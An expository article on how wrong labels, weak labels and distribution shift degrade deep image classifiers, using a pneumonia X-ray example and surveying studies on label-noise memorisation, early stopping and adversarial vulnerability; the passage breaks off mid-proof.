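# How wrong labels, weak labels and covariate shift make deep networks less reliable

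## Labels, inputs and the meanings of robustness

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. In supervised learning, engineers set those parameters using labelled examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the objects in them. The trained network, or model, then predicts labels for new inputs. This works well only if most of the labels are right and the examples resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. But people mislabel difficult images, automatic labelling adds errors of its own, and a model that works in one place often fails in another.

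Most of the definitions below use the same example, a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its developers train it on X-rays from one hospital and then install it in another with different scanners.

### Training on labelled pairs

Each training example pairs an input x, the film as a grid of pixel brightnesses, with a label y, either "pneumonia" or "healthy". For any film the network computes a probability for each label, and a loss function scores that output against the recorded label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the recorded label is "pneumonia" and 2.30 when it is "healthy". Training changes the parameters in small steps that lower the loss, over many passes through the examples. It does not check whether the recorded labels are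 correct, so if the film does show pneumonia and a clerk typed "healthy", training lowers the loss of 2.30 by making the network give "healthy" a higher probability for that film.

Developers normally split their labelled data into a training set to fit the model's parameters, a validation set to monitor progress, and a test set, used only at the end, to measure performance on unseen films (Castro, Walker and Glocker, *Causality matters in medical imaging*, 2019). Label errors in the training set alter the model, those in the validation set alter the settings developers choose, and those in the test set alter what developers can claim about the result (Gala, *Imperfect and uncertain labels in computer vision*, lecture, 2026). Once the model is in use in a hospital, no correct labels arrive with the films, so a drop in accuracy can go unnoticed.

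### What can change between training and use

The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of meeting a particular film together with a particular label. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes how often each sort of film turns up. P(y | x) is the probability of each label given the film, and it need not be 0 or 1, since some films fit either diagnosis. The network estimates P(y | x). Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of x and y in training and the one in use. In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). Label noise does not change P(x), but it corrupts P(y | x) in the training data.

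Suppose the second hospital has older patients. Films of old lungs become more common, but the probability of each label for a given film, P(y | x), stays the same, so this is covariate shift. A model that has learned P(y | x) well can still predict accurately if its training films included enough old lungs.

The new scanners are harder to classify, and the literature does not agree on what to call the change. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) counts a change of scanner as covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) does too, but also lists imaging devices under "conditional shift", a change in P(x | y). Castro and colleagues prefer a separate term, acquisition shift, because the anatomy stays the same and only the picture of it changes.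 The answer depends on whether identical pixels can come from both machines and mean different things. If a grey patch indicates fluid on the old scanner and normal tissue on the new one, P(y | x) has changed. If the two machines never produce the same film, a single P(y | x) can cover both, and the change is a covariate shift, though an awkward one because the model had no examples of the new kind of film.

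*A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a change of scanner can affect a network's performance. The team trained a network to separate films of COVID-19 patients from films of healthy controls, using 300 films from a Fujifilm machine at one Spanish hospital. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen diseased film above a randomly chosen healthy one; chance level is 0.5. Compared with new films from the original hospital, the AUC was 0.098 lower on films from the same model of machine at a second hospital. It was 0.189 lower on films from a Carestream machine there, and 0.335 lower, at chance level, on films from a General Electric machine. Half the films in every test set showed COVID-19, and the labelling criteria were the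 same throughout, so class frequencies and definitions explain little of the drop. The team attributed 0.146 of the 0.335, the largest share, to the way the General Electric machine turns exposure into brightness, which is linear where the other two are logarithmic. They attributed the rest to differences between the hospitals (0.098) and between the machines' image processing (0.091). This explanation is tentative because each test set had only 94 films and the study used one machine of each make, but the drop to chance level is too large to blame on small samples.

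Label shift is a change in class frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define it as a change in P(y) while P(x | y), the range of films that each condition produces, stays the same. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found pneumonia in 34.2% of the films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.0% of those from an Indiana network. If a shadow appears on 80% of pneumonia films and 10% of healthy ones in both places, then by Bayes' rule a film with that shadow has an 81% chance of being pneumonia at Mount Sinai and a 7% chance in Indiana. So P(y | x) changes under label shift even though the disease looks the same everywhere. Roschewitz and colleagues define prevalence shift with P(y | x) held fixed, which does not fit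 this case. With P(y | x) fixed, P(y) could change only if P(x) did, which would be covariate shift.

Lipton and colleagues correct for label shift by estimating the new class frequencies from the model's own outputs, with no new labels. If a model flags 80% of pneumonia films and 10% of healthy ones, and at the new hospital it flags 17% of all films, the pneumonia rate r must satisfy 0.8r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.17, so r is 10%. This calculation is valid only if P(x | y) stays the same. If a new scanner raised the false alarm rate from 10% to 16%, the model would also flag about 17% of films at a hospital where only 1% show pneumonia. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against mistaking a scanner change for a change in class frequencies, because correcting for the wrong one can badly distort the model's probabilities.

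Differences in frequency can also mislead a model during training. Zech and colleagues pooled films from Mount Sinai with films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% showed pneumonia. Ranking the pooled films by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the film more than 99.9% of the time, so a model could use this shortcut. The pneumonia model trained on the pooled films reached an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two sources and 0.815 on films from Indiana. Traces of the hospital are a spurious feature because they predict the label in the training data but not in general.

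The correct label can change as well. If the two hospitals use different criteria for pneumonia, the correct label for the same film can differ between them, so P(y | x) differs by definition. This is concept shift. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) compared the original labels on NIH films with labels that other groups had given the same films. For pneumonia, the F1 score between the two sets was as low as 10% (F1 measures agreement on positive cases, and 100% is perfect). Models for some findings, such as an enlarged heart, transferred well between collections, while others transferred erratically. They concluded that concept shift deserves more attention than covariate shift. The disagreement over labels is hard to dismiss, but that conclusion is less secure, because software had extracted the NIH labels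 from written reports and some of the disagreement may be plain error. In the Spanish study, moreover, performance fell to chance with the criteria held constant.

### Label noise

Label noise is any difference between recorded labels and correct ones. Researchers classify it by what the chance of an error depends on.

In uniform label noise, the chance that a label is wrong is the same for every example. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, give the standard formula, in which, with K classes, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each of the other classes with probability δ/(K − 1). In class-dependent label noise, the chance depends on the true class, and a K × K table of flip probabilities, called the transition matrix, describes the noise completely. In input-dependent label noise, the chance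 also depends on the individual input. Some papers use other names for these types; *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) uses "symmetric", "asymmetric" and "instance-dependent". Human label noise, the mistakes people make when labelling, is largely input-dependent, because people mislabel ambiguous inputs and confuse similar classes.

The invented figures below show all three cases for the X-ray example. One film in five is faint, regardless of diagnosis, and half of all films show pneumonia. One label in ten is wrong in each case.

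| Label noise | Healthy film recorded as pneumonia | Pneumonia film recorded as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 10% |
| Class-dependent | 4% | 16% |
| Input-dependent, distinct film | 4% | 4% |
| Input-dependent, faint film | 4% | 64% |

Suppose a network learned the recorded frequencies perfectly and always chose the likelier label, and let p be the true probability of pneumonia given the film. Under uniform noise, the recorded frequency of pneumonia is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. This is above one half exactly when p is, so the network makes the same decisions as it would with perfect labels. Under class-dependent noise, the frequency is 0.04 + 0.8p, which reaches one half only at p = 0.575, so the network gets films with p between 0.5 and 0.575 wrong. For faint films under input-dependent noise, the frequency is 0.04 + 0.32p, which never exceeds 0.36. The network therefore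 misses every faint case of pneumonia, and more films with labels of the same quality would not help. Over all films, the input-dependent errors average 4% and 16%, the same as in the class-dependent row, so somebody who audited only the error rate for each class could not distinguish the two kinds of noise.

Experiments suggest that the pattern of label errors matters as well as the rate. Islam and colleagues degraded images with known amounts of blur, noise and other damage, and took labels for them from a pool of classifiers. Two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, then failed in ways that did not appear at similar error rates when the errors came from fallible raters. Gala describes uniform noise as generally the least harmful pattern and also the least realistic, and notes that published claims about whether classifiers withstand label noise seem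 to contradict each other. Whether they withstand it depends on the pattern of errors, how many clean labels remain and when training stops.

### Weak labels

A weak label comes from a cheap, imprecise source, such as a written rule, a web tag or a less capable model. The usual classification is the one in Zhou, in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, which *Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation of Satellite Images for Land Cover Mapping* (2020) summarises:

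- Incomplete supervision: a few examples have labels and many have none.
- Inexact supervision: the labels are coarser than the task requires. A land-cover map may have a lower resolution than the satellite image it describes, and "pneumonia" for a whole film is inexact if the task is to outline the affected part of the lung.
- Inaccurate supervision: some of the labels are wrong.

One dataset can have all of these faults, so *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) draws them as the axes of a cube. Zech and colleagues' labels for the Mount Sinai films are a clear example of inaccurate supervision. They recorded a hernia whenever the word "hernia" appeared in the radiologist's report. This rule would also record a hernia for every report that reads "no hernia", so its errors depend on the input.

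Weak labels and label noise overlap, but "weak" refers to a label's source and "noise" to its being wrong. A good rule may label nearly every film correctly, which an expert may fail to do at the end of a long shift.

### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" can mean that a model stays accurate under distribution shift. This is judged by comparing in-distribution accuracy, on new data drawn like the training data, with out-of-distribution accuracy, on data drawn differently. It can also mean that a model has low adversarial error, the share of inputs that some small, deliberately chosen change causes it to get wrong. And it can mean that a model is accurate on correctly labelled test data even though it was trained on corrupt data. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, stress that natural shifts are distinct from adversarial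 examples, since a change as mild as a new camera angle or a little blur can cause a natural shift.

A toy example shows that a model can tolerate wrong labels and a change of scanner yet fail against small adversarial changes. Suppose each film has 100 pixels, with brightness measured from a neutral grey. Pixels average 0.1 in films showing pneumonia and -0.1 in healthy ones, and each varies randomly and independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model that averages the pixels and answers "pneumonia" when the result is positive is almost never wrong, because averaging reduces the standard deviation to 0.03. Uniform noise in a tenth of the training labels would shrink the apparent difference between the classes but not reverse it, so training would still arrive at this rule. On a grainier scanner, with twice the random variation, the model would still be right about 95% of the time.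 But an adversary who moves every pixel by 0.2 in the wrong direction, which is less than the standard deviation of a single pixel, makes the model wrong on nearly every film.

Suppose that staff at the first hospital put a metal marker on the films of pneumonia patients. One extra pixel is 1 with the marker and 0 without it. A model that uses only this pixel, and predicts pneumonia when its value is above 0.5, has an adversarial error of zero against changes of up to 0.2. It would also survive the label noise. At a hospital that does not use markers, it misses every case. Real systems can face a milder version of this trade-off. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, note that adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, can make the model less robust to some ordinary corruptions.

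### Interpolation and benign overfitting

A third toy model stores all the training films and gives each new film the recorded label of the most similar stored film. This model has no robustness to corrupted training data. If uniform noise has made a tenth of the labels wrong, it gets about a tenth of new films wrong, even when the most similar film always has the same true diagnosis.

This model interpolates, meaning it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Large neural networks can do the same, even when labels are assigned at random. They are often overparameterised, with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse simplified networks, measuring overparameterisation as the ratio of hidden units to training examples.

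Interpolating noisy labels does not always reduce test accuracy as much as it does for the copying model. When it does little harm to accuracy on ordinary test data, researchers call it benign overfitting. For example, a model could follow the averaging rule everywhere except in a tiny region around each mislabelled film, where it returns the recorded label. New films almost never fall in those regions, so test accuracy barely changes. But an adversary who searches for the regions may find them, so benign overfitting can still increase adversarial error.

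## Training image classifiers on wrong labels

Deep networks can tolerate wrong labels much better or much worse than the copying model does, depending largely on which examples are mislabeled. To measure this, researchers train image classifiers on data with some wrong labels and test them on clean data, meaning new images with correct labels.

### Memorising random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that ordinary networks can memorise random labels. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, and replaced all 50,000 training labels with random ones. A standard network reached 100% accuracy on the training set but 9.78% on test images, which is chance level for ten classes. The same network scored 86% to 89% on test images after training on the true labels.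 On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels.

The networks' ability to fit random labels was a problem for the usual explanations of why a trained model works on new data, because those explanations relied on limits to what the model could fit. With regularisation, the family of techniques meant to discourage overfitting, the ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels.

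When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the corrupted share. Fitting wrong labels therefore did not erase what the networks had learned from the correct ones. But corrupting a label also removed a correct one, so the experiment could not separate the harm done by wrong labels from that of having fewer correct ones.

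### One correct label among a hundred random ones

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, separated the effect of wrong labels from the effect of having fewer correct ones by keeping the correctly labelled examples and adding randomly labelled ones. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they added up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one, and a small convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on clean test data. A perceptron, a much simpler model, reached 40%. With ten random labels per correct one on CIFAR-10, a large network reached 85%. With five on ImageNet, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 70% of the time.

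The MNIST result is possible because the correct label is still the most common one for each digit. Of every 101 labels on images of a 3, one is deliberately correct and 100 are random, so the expected count is 11 for "3" and 10 for each other digit, even though about 89% of the labels are wrong. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule. With c classes, uniform label noise leaves the correct class ahead until the share of wrong labels reaches (c − 1)/c, which for ten classes is 90%, just above the share in the MNIST experiment.

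The network needs more data because chance can easily erase a lead of one vote in 101. Suppose that training in effect pools the labels of similar images, and that k of these images are labelled correctly and 100 × k are labelled at random. On average, the correct class leads any particular wrong class by k votes. Each random label raises that lead by one with probability 0.1 and lowers it by one with probability 0.1, so the standard deviation of the lead is √(0.2 × 100 × k), or about 4.5√k. When k is 1, the count is nearly useless because the average lead is 1 and the standard deviation is 4.5, but when k is 1,000, the average lead is 1,000 and the standard deviation is only 141.

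By the same calculation, the number of correct labels needed should grow in proportion to the number of random labels per correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found that it grew slightly faster than that. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, their network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50, so the full training set grew from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000.

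Rolnick and colleagues reused each image many times with different labels, which made memorisation harder than usual because no model can fit contradictory labels for the same image. To check whether this affected the results, they took 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST digits and put the random labels on fresh images. The results were essentially the same, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so the check could cover at most 23 random labels per correct one.

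This tolerance ends when a wrong label becomes more common than the right one within a class. If annotators label 60% of the cats in a balanced ten-class dataset as dogs and make no other mistakes, only 6% of all labels are wrong. But a photograph of a cat is more likely to be labeled "dog" than "cat", so a network that learns the recorded frequencies will call cats dogs, and more data of the same kind will not correct the error. Test accuracy could fall by as much as ten percentage points, because cats make up a tenth of the images. When all the wrong labels in a class are the same, the threshold that Oyen and colleagues derive drops from 90% to 50%.

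If label errors also depend on the input, even a low overall error rate can make a wrong label the most common one in some region. In experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, Oyen and colleagues concentrated the errors on examples far from any class boundary, where they could create a false boundary. Accuracy fell markedly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong.

### Which labels a network learns first

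Networks that eventually fit every label usually fit some sooner than others. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) compared training on real data with training on noise and found that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), explains this order by how each example changes the parameters during training, pushing them in the direction that would lower its own loss. The pushes from correctly labelled horses add up because they point in similar directions, while those from horses with random wrong labels point towards "ship", "frog" and "truck" and largely cancel. Rolnick and colleagues found some support for this explanation, as their networks tolerated random labels better when each training step averaged over more examples.

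Under cross-entropy loss, an example contributes a smaller gradient as the network gives its recorded label a probability closer to 1. Later in training, when the network fits the correctly labelled examples, most of the remaining gradient comes from the mislabelled ones. The network can then lower its loss further only by fitting those examples individually.

Early stopping means ending training before the network has memorised the wrong labels, which can prevent a large loss of accuracy. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) trained a network from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 100 of the ImageNet classes, with uniform noise in 60% of the labels. Its accuracy on clean images peaked at 44.6% during training but had fallen to 26.0% by the end.

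Under uniform noise, the peak in clean accuracy can be found with noisy validation labels. As long as the noise is below the threshold, a model that gets more true labels right will also match more noisy ones, so both accuracies should peak at about the same time. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tested this on simple fully connected networks. When training was stopped based on accuracy on 1,000 noisily labelled validation examples, clean test accuracy was only 0.8 percentage points lower than at the best possible stopping point. The method would be less safe if cats were labelled as dogs, because a model that learned this mistake would score higher on validation labels that contain it too.

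Networks sometimes fit wrong labels before they learn shared patterns. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks trained on arithmetic tasks, using the whole training set for each step instead of a small batch. Early in training, these networks fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones, as did a small network trained on MNIST. The paper's proposed explanation is that an example with a wrong label can change the network's weights more than one with a correct label.

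Memorising wrong labels does not always do enough harm for early stopping to matter. In one experiment, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) trained five network designs to distinguish cats from dogs with a fifth of the labels randomised. All five eventually memorised the randomised labels completely, but their test error stayed close to its lowest level, so early stopping would have gained almost nothing.

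### Errors from web searches

Few real datasets contain random labels, although these are easy to produce and study. Jiang and colleagues built the first controlled test of label errors from the web. They collected images mainly by searching Google for class names and asked three to five annotators whether each label was right, which produced about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. They then replaced between 0% and 80% of the correct images in Mini-ImageNet and Stanford Cars, which has 8,144 training photographs of 196 types of car, with wrongly labelled web images. For comparison, they made versions with the same rates of uniform label noise.

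On Stanford Cars with 60% of labels wrong, a network trained from scratch reached 66.2% accuracy with web errors and 9.1% with uniform noise. Both training sets had about 17 correctly labeled photographs per type of car, so the difference must come from the wrong ones. The 9.1% result also shows that the label-counting argument depends heavily on plentiful data. With 196 classes, the correct label remains the most common under uniform noise until 99.5% of labels are wrong, but 17 correct examples per class were too few for the network to learn it.

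Uniform noise puts wrong labels on photographs of cars that the network must recognise, whereas web errors often involve images that belong to none of the dataset's classes. Jiang and Yang (2020), in *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, mention that a search for ladybugs also returns flies, which are not among the dataset's classes. A network that memorises a fly as a ladybug loses little accuracy on a test without flies. Other mislabelled web images resemble the class they are labelled as, such as a Honda Accord labelled as a Honda Civic, and the network may still learn something useful from them. Rolnick and colleagues had found a similar effect on CIFAR-10. Randomly labelled images from a different dataset lowered accuracy only about half as much as randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, and randomly labelled static did not lower it at all.

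Oyen and colleagues object that experiments with web errors change the images as well as the labels, which makes the results hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues partly addressed this by building training sets in which all the images, whether correctly or incorrectly labeled, came from the web. Accuracy still varied much less across noise rates than under uniform noise.

The advantage of web errors seen on Stanford Cars does not always hold. Jiang and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it on Mini-ImageNet with 60% wrong labels. Accuracy peaked at 78.6% with web errors and 80.5% with uniform noise, then fell to 70.3% and 40.9% by the end of training. Uniform noise therefore did slightly less damage than web errors only if training stopped at the right moment. This experiment favours early stopping, because the network had already learned the Mini-ImageNet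 classes from clean labels.

Jiang and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly from its peak to its final value under web errors, and hardly at all on Stanford Cars. They suggest that networks may not learn shared patterns first in this setting. One reason to doubt this is that, in their own tables, the accuracy of networks trained from scratch on Stanford Cars with 30% uniform noise also hardly fell, from 62.7% to 62.6%. A small fall could also mean that memorising the wrong images did little extra harm. Under either explanation, early stopping may help little with web labels.

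### Errors made by people

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied human label noise by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, with three workers per image. Single workers disagreed with the original labels, which the team treated as correct, on 17% to 18% of images. A majority vote reduced this to 9%. For a harder test, the team picked a wrong label whenever at least one of the three workers had given one, which raised the rate to 40%. They called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10N.

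Each set of human labels had a synthetic counterpart with the same confusion rates between classes. If people had labeled a tenth of the trucks "automobile", the counterpart gave that label to a tenth of the trucks, chosen at random. The human errors were more harmful. Standard training on the set with 40% wrong human labels gave 77.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 86.7% for its synthetic counterpart and 92.9% for clean labels.

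Since the class-by-class rates matched, the difference must lie in which images had the wrong labels. Wei and colleagues grouped similar images within each class and found that the confusion rates differed between groups far more than chance could explain. If most of the errors fall on trucks that look like cars, "automobile" can become the majority label for those trucks while "truck" remains by far the most common label for trucks overall. The faint X-ray films in the earlier example failed for the same reason.

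Jiang and colleagues found real errors less harmful than synthetic ones when they compared images that often lay outside the task with uniform noise. Wei and colleagues found real errors more harmful, but they compared mistakes between similar classes with synthetic mistakes between the same classes. The two studies used different kinds of real and synthetic errors, so their results do not contradict each other.

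| Training set | Wrong labels | Accuracy with real errors | Accuracy with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars, from scratch, best point | 60% | 66.2% (web) | 9.1% (uniform) |
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch, best point | 60% | 57.6% (web) | 44.6% (uniform) |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained, best point | 60% | 78.6% (web) | 80.5% (uniform) |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained, end of training | 60% | 70.3% (web) | 40.9% (uniform) |
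| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17% | 85.0% (human) | 91.0% (class-matched) |
| CIFAR-10, wrong label chosen if available | 40% | 77.7% (human) | 86.7% (class-matched) |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 40% | 55.5% (human) | 56.7% (class-matched) |

The last row comes from a second set of human labels, for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There the gap was no larger than the variation between training runs. One likely reason is that Wei and colleagues found no significant sign that errors depended on the image in about half of the classes. Some of the labels counted as wrong were also defensible. For example, workers tended to choose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, but the official label was "flatfish".

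The size of the CIFAR-10 effect depends on how the team collected the labels. The images are only 32 pixels wide, and workers earned three cents for every ten images, plus bonuses for volume, which encouraged haste. An earlier project that screened out careless workers had an error rate of about 5% on CIFAR-10 test images. The set with 40% wrong labels is also artificial, because the team selected for mistakes.

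Better training methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. One, DivideMix, trains two networks and discards labels that look wrong while still learning from their images. It reached 92.6% accuracy on the set with 40% wrong labels, almost the same as standard training on clean labels. However, Islam and colleagues found that DivideMix failed on blurred and otherwise degraded images, so it may not work as well on other datasets.

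### How human errors mislead a network

Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, looked more closely at the wrong labels in CIFAR-10N. They measured memorisation as the difference between the probability that a network predicts an example's recorded label when trained with that example and the probability that it does so when trained without it. A large difference means that the network had to memorise the label. They trained 1,500 networks to estimate these probabilities.

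Networks predicted many of the wrong human labels even when the mislabelled images were left out of training. For instance, a network trained without a particular image of a deer still classified it as a horse, because similar deer in the training set were labelled "horse". This happened much less often with synthetic errors. Methods that detect wrong labels by looking for memorisation will tend to miss such human errors, since the network learns them the same way it learns correct patterns.

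The learned errors formed tight clusters of similar images, so Lim and colleagues built a simulation that mislabels whole clusters. With 35% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the methods they tested were 4.5 to 9 percentage points less accurate with these clustered errors than with an existing simulation that places errors near the boundaries between classes. This result agrees with the theory of Oyen and colleagues, but the simulation may be harsher than real annotation because it flips every label within a chosen distance of a cluster's centre.

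*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues, 2025) examines where in a network wrong labels do damage. It compares the hidden layers of networks trained on clean and noisy labels by checking whether images that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. In large networks, moderate uniform noise barely changed the hidden layers, and most of the damage was in the final layer, which turns their output into class scores. If this holds more widely, retraining only the final layer on a few clean labels could repair much of the harm. It may not hold for human errors, which a network can learn as patterns. With entirely random labels, the hidden layers became less useful than those of a network with random parameters.

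*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) suggests that tolerance of wrong labels does not depend entirely on the order of learning. It considers a network picked at random from all those of a given size that fit every training label, and proves that this network will usually be accurate on new data too if a much smaller network could compute the correct answers. This is because a small network can be extended into a larger one in a vast number of ways, so good solutions greatly outnumber bad ones. When a share ε of the labels is corrupted, even by an adversary, the error is at most about W × ε, where W is the width of the network, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a network 1,000 units wide, this bound reaches 100%, and so is uninformative, once about one label in 1,000 is wrong. The result supports the idea that fitting wrong labels need not ruin a network, but it cannot explain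 accuracy at the noise rates in the experiments above.

### When label noise helps

Researchers have found two situations in which noisy training labels improve accuracy. One is when the network is small. Umar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits, and random label noise lowered the test error of those with too few parameters to fit all the labels. Label noise made no significant difference to small networks on CIFAR-10.

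Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, used label noise as part of the training method, flipping a small, newly chosen share of the labels at every step. They analysed a two-layer network whose inputs combine a weak useful signal with strong nuisance features. Ordinary training fits the labels by memorising the nuisance features, and they proved that its test error stays at 24% or more, compared with 50% for guessing. The changing flips prevent the network from settling on memorised details while it continues to learn the signal, and the test error becomes very small when the inputs have enough dimensions. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the method also beat ordinary training, and its advantage grew with the noise.

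This does not justify leaving mistakes in a dataset. The flips that Huang and colleagues used change at every step and average out, so each example has its correct label most of the time. A mislabelled photograph keeps the same wrong label on every pass, so the network can eventually memorise it.

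## Fitted label noise and adversarial examples

A network that fits wrong labels can stay accurate on ordinary test data but still make errors that an adversary can find. Label noise can therefore raise adversarial error much more than test error.

### Errors that ordinary tests miss

Suppose a clerk labels an X-ray of healthy lungs "pneumonia" and the network fits that label. The network then misclassifies that X-ray. If another X-ray of healthy lungs differs from it by at most ρ in each pixel, where ρ is the attack size, an adversary can cause an error by changing the second X-ray into the first.

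Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, showed how such errors can be almost everywhere and still hardly affect test accuracy. They compared two rules that fit every training label. One copies the label of the nearest training example. The other divides the space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, with training examples at the corners. It then averages the corner labels, giving nearer corners more weight. If one corner of a shape has a wrong label, the copying rule is wrong in about 1/d of that shape, where d is the number of dimensions, and the averaging rule is wrong in 1/2^d. In ten dimensions, that is about 1/10 compared with 1/1,024.

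They also proved a general result for interpolating classifiers whose accuracy approaches the best possible as the training set grows. If every input has some chance of a wrong label, then with enough data such a classifier makes an error within any chosen distance of every input, even though the total probability of the errors shrinks towards zero. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough.

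### Experiments with digits and photographs

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested whether wrong labels make real networks easier to attack. For their simplest dataset, toy-MNIST, they made 4,000 training examples by copying one of two MNIST images, a 0 or a 1, and adding random noise to the pixels. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a small network on the examples and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the network's loss. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range (64/255).

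When the pixel noise was weak, the copies of each digit were almost identical, so the network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones and failed to fit their wrong labels. Both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With stronger pixel noise, the network could memorise each label from the random details of the image. Adversarial error then rose steeply with the share of flipped labels, while test error stayed close to zero over part of that range.

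On the full MNIST dataset, too, adversarial error rose sharply as the team randomised more of the training labels, while test error grew much more slowly. On CIFAR-10, very small attacks were enough to cause high adversarial error. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) takes two data points from the earlier results for DenseNet121, a 121-layer network. Adversarial error reached about 80% with a noise rate of 0.7 and an attack size of 0.001, and also with a noise rate of 0.1 and an attack size of 0.004. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary image file.

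Early stopping should reduce this vulnerability, because a network that has not fitted a wrong label is not forced to misclassify that image. The toy experiment with weak pixel noise supports this, since adversarial error stayed low when the network could not memorise the wrong labels. But early stopping cannot remove mistakes that the network has already learned as patterns, which may happen when the wrong labels come from human error.

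Test accuracy can also fall when a network fits every training label, including the wrong ones. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a standard image network overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Its theoretical analysis links the failure to having too few parameters relative to the number of training examples. On large datasets, fitted label noise may therefore reduce accuracy on both ordinary test data and adversarial examples.

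### How much label noise guarantees vulnerability

Sanyal and colleagues proved that interpolating label noise causes adversarial error if the data fall into dense clusters, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal removed these assumptions, which they considered doubtful for real images. Their theorem covers two classes, where every input x has a correct label f*(x) and each training label is flipped independently with probability η. The adversarial error of a classifier f, which they call adversarial risk, is the probability that f(z) differs from f*(x) for some point z within distance ρ of a new input x.

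The theorem uses five more quantities:

- C is a region of the input space, and μ(C) is the probability that a new input falls in it.
- N is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover C. A ball is the set of all points within a given distance of a centre.
- m is the number of training examples.
- δ is the largest acceptable probability that the guarantee fails.

Suppose that

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) × log(2N/δ),

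where log is the natural logarithm. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m training labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4. The type of classifier and the training method make no difference.

For example, let C be the set of all possible inputs, so that μ(C) = 1, and suppose 100 balls cover it. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 8,000 × log(4,000), or about 66,000 training examples. About 6,600 of them will have wrong labels. Any classifier that fits them all can be attacked successfully on at least a quarter of new inputs, even if its ordinary test error is close to zero.

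The proof shows that enough of the balls will contain wrong labels. It starts with whichever true class accounts for at least half the probability of C. In the example, at least about 33,000 training examples should belong to that class, and the proof uses a conservative count of half that, about 16,600.

Some of the 100 balls may contain so little of the class that no training example falls in them. The proof discards every ball that holds less than 1/(2N), here 1/200, of the class's probability. At most 100 balls are discarded, so together they hold less than half of that probability, and the remaining balls hold more than half.

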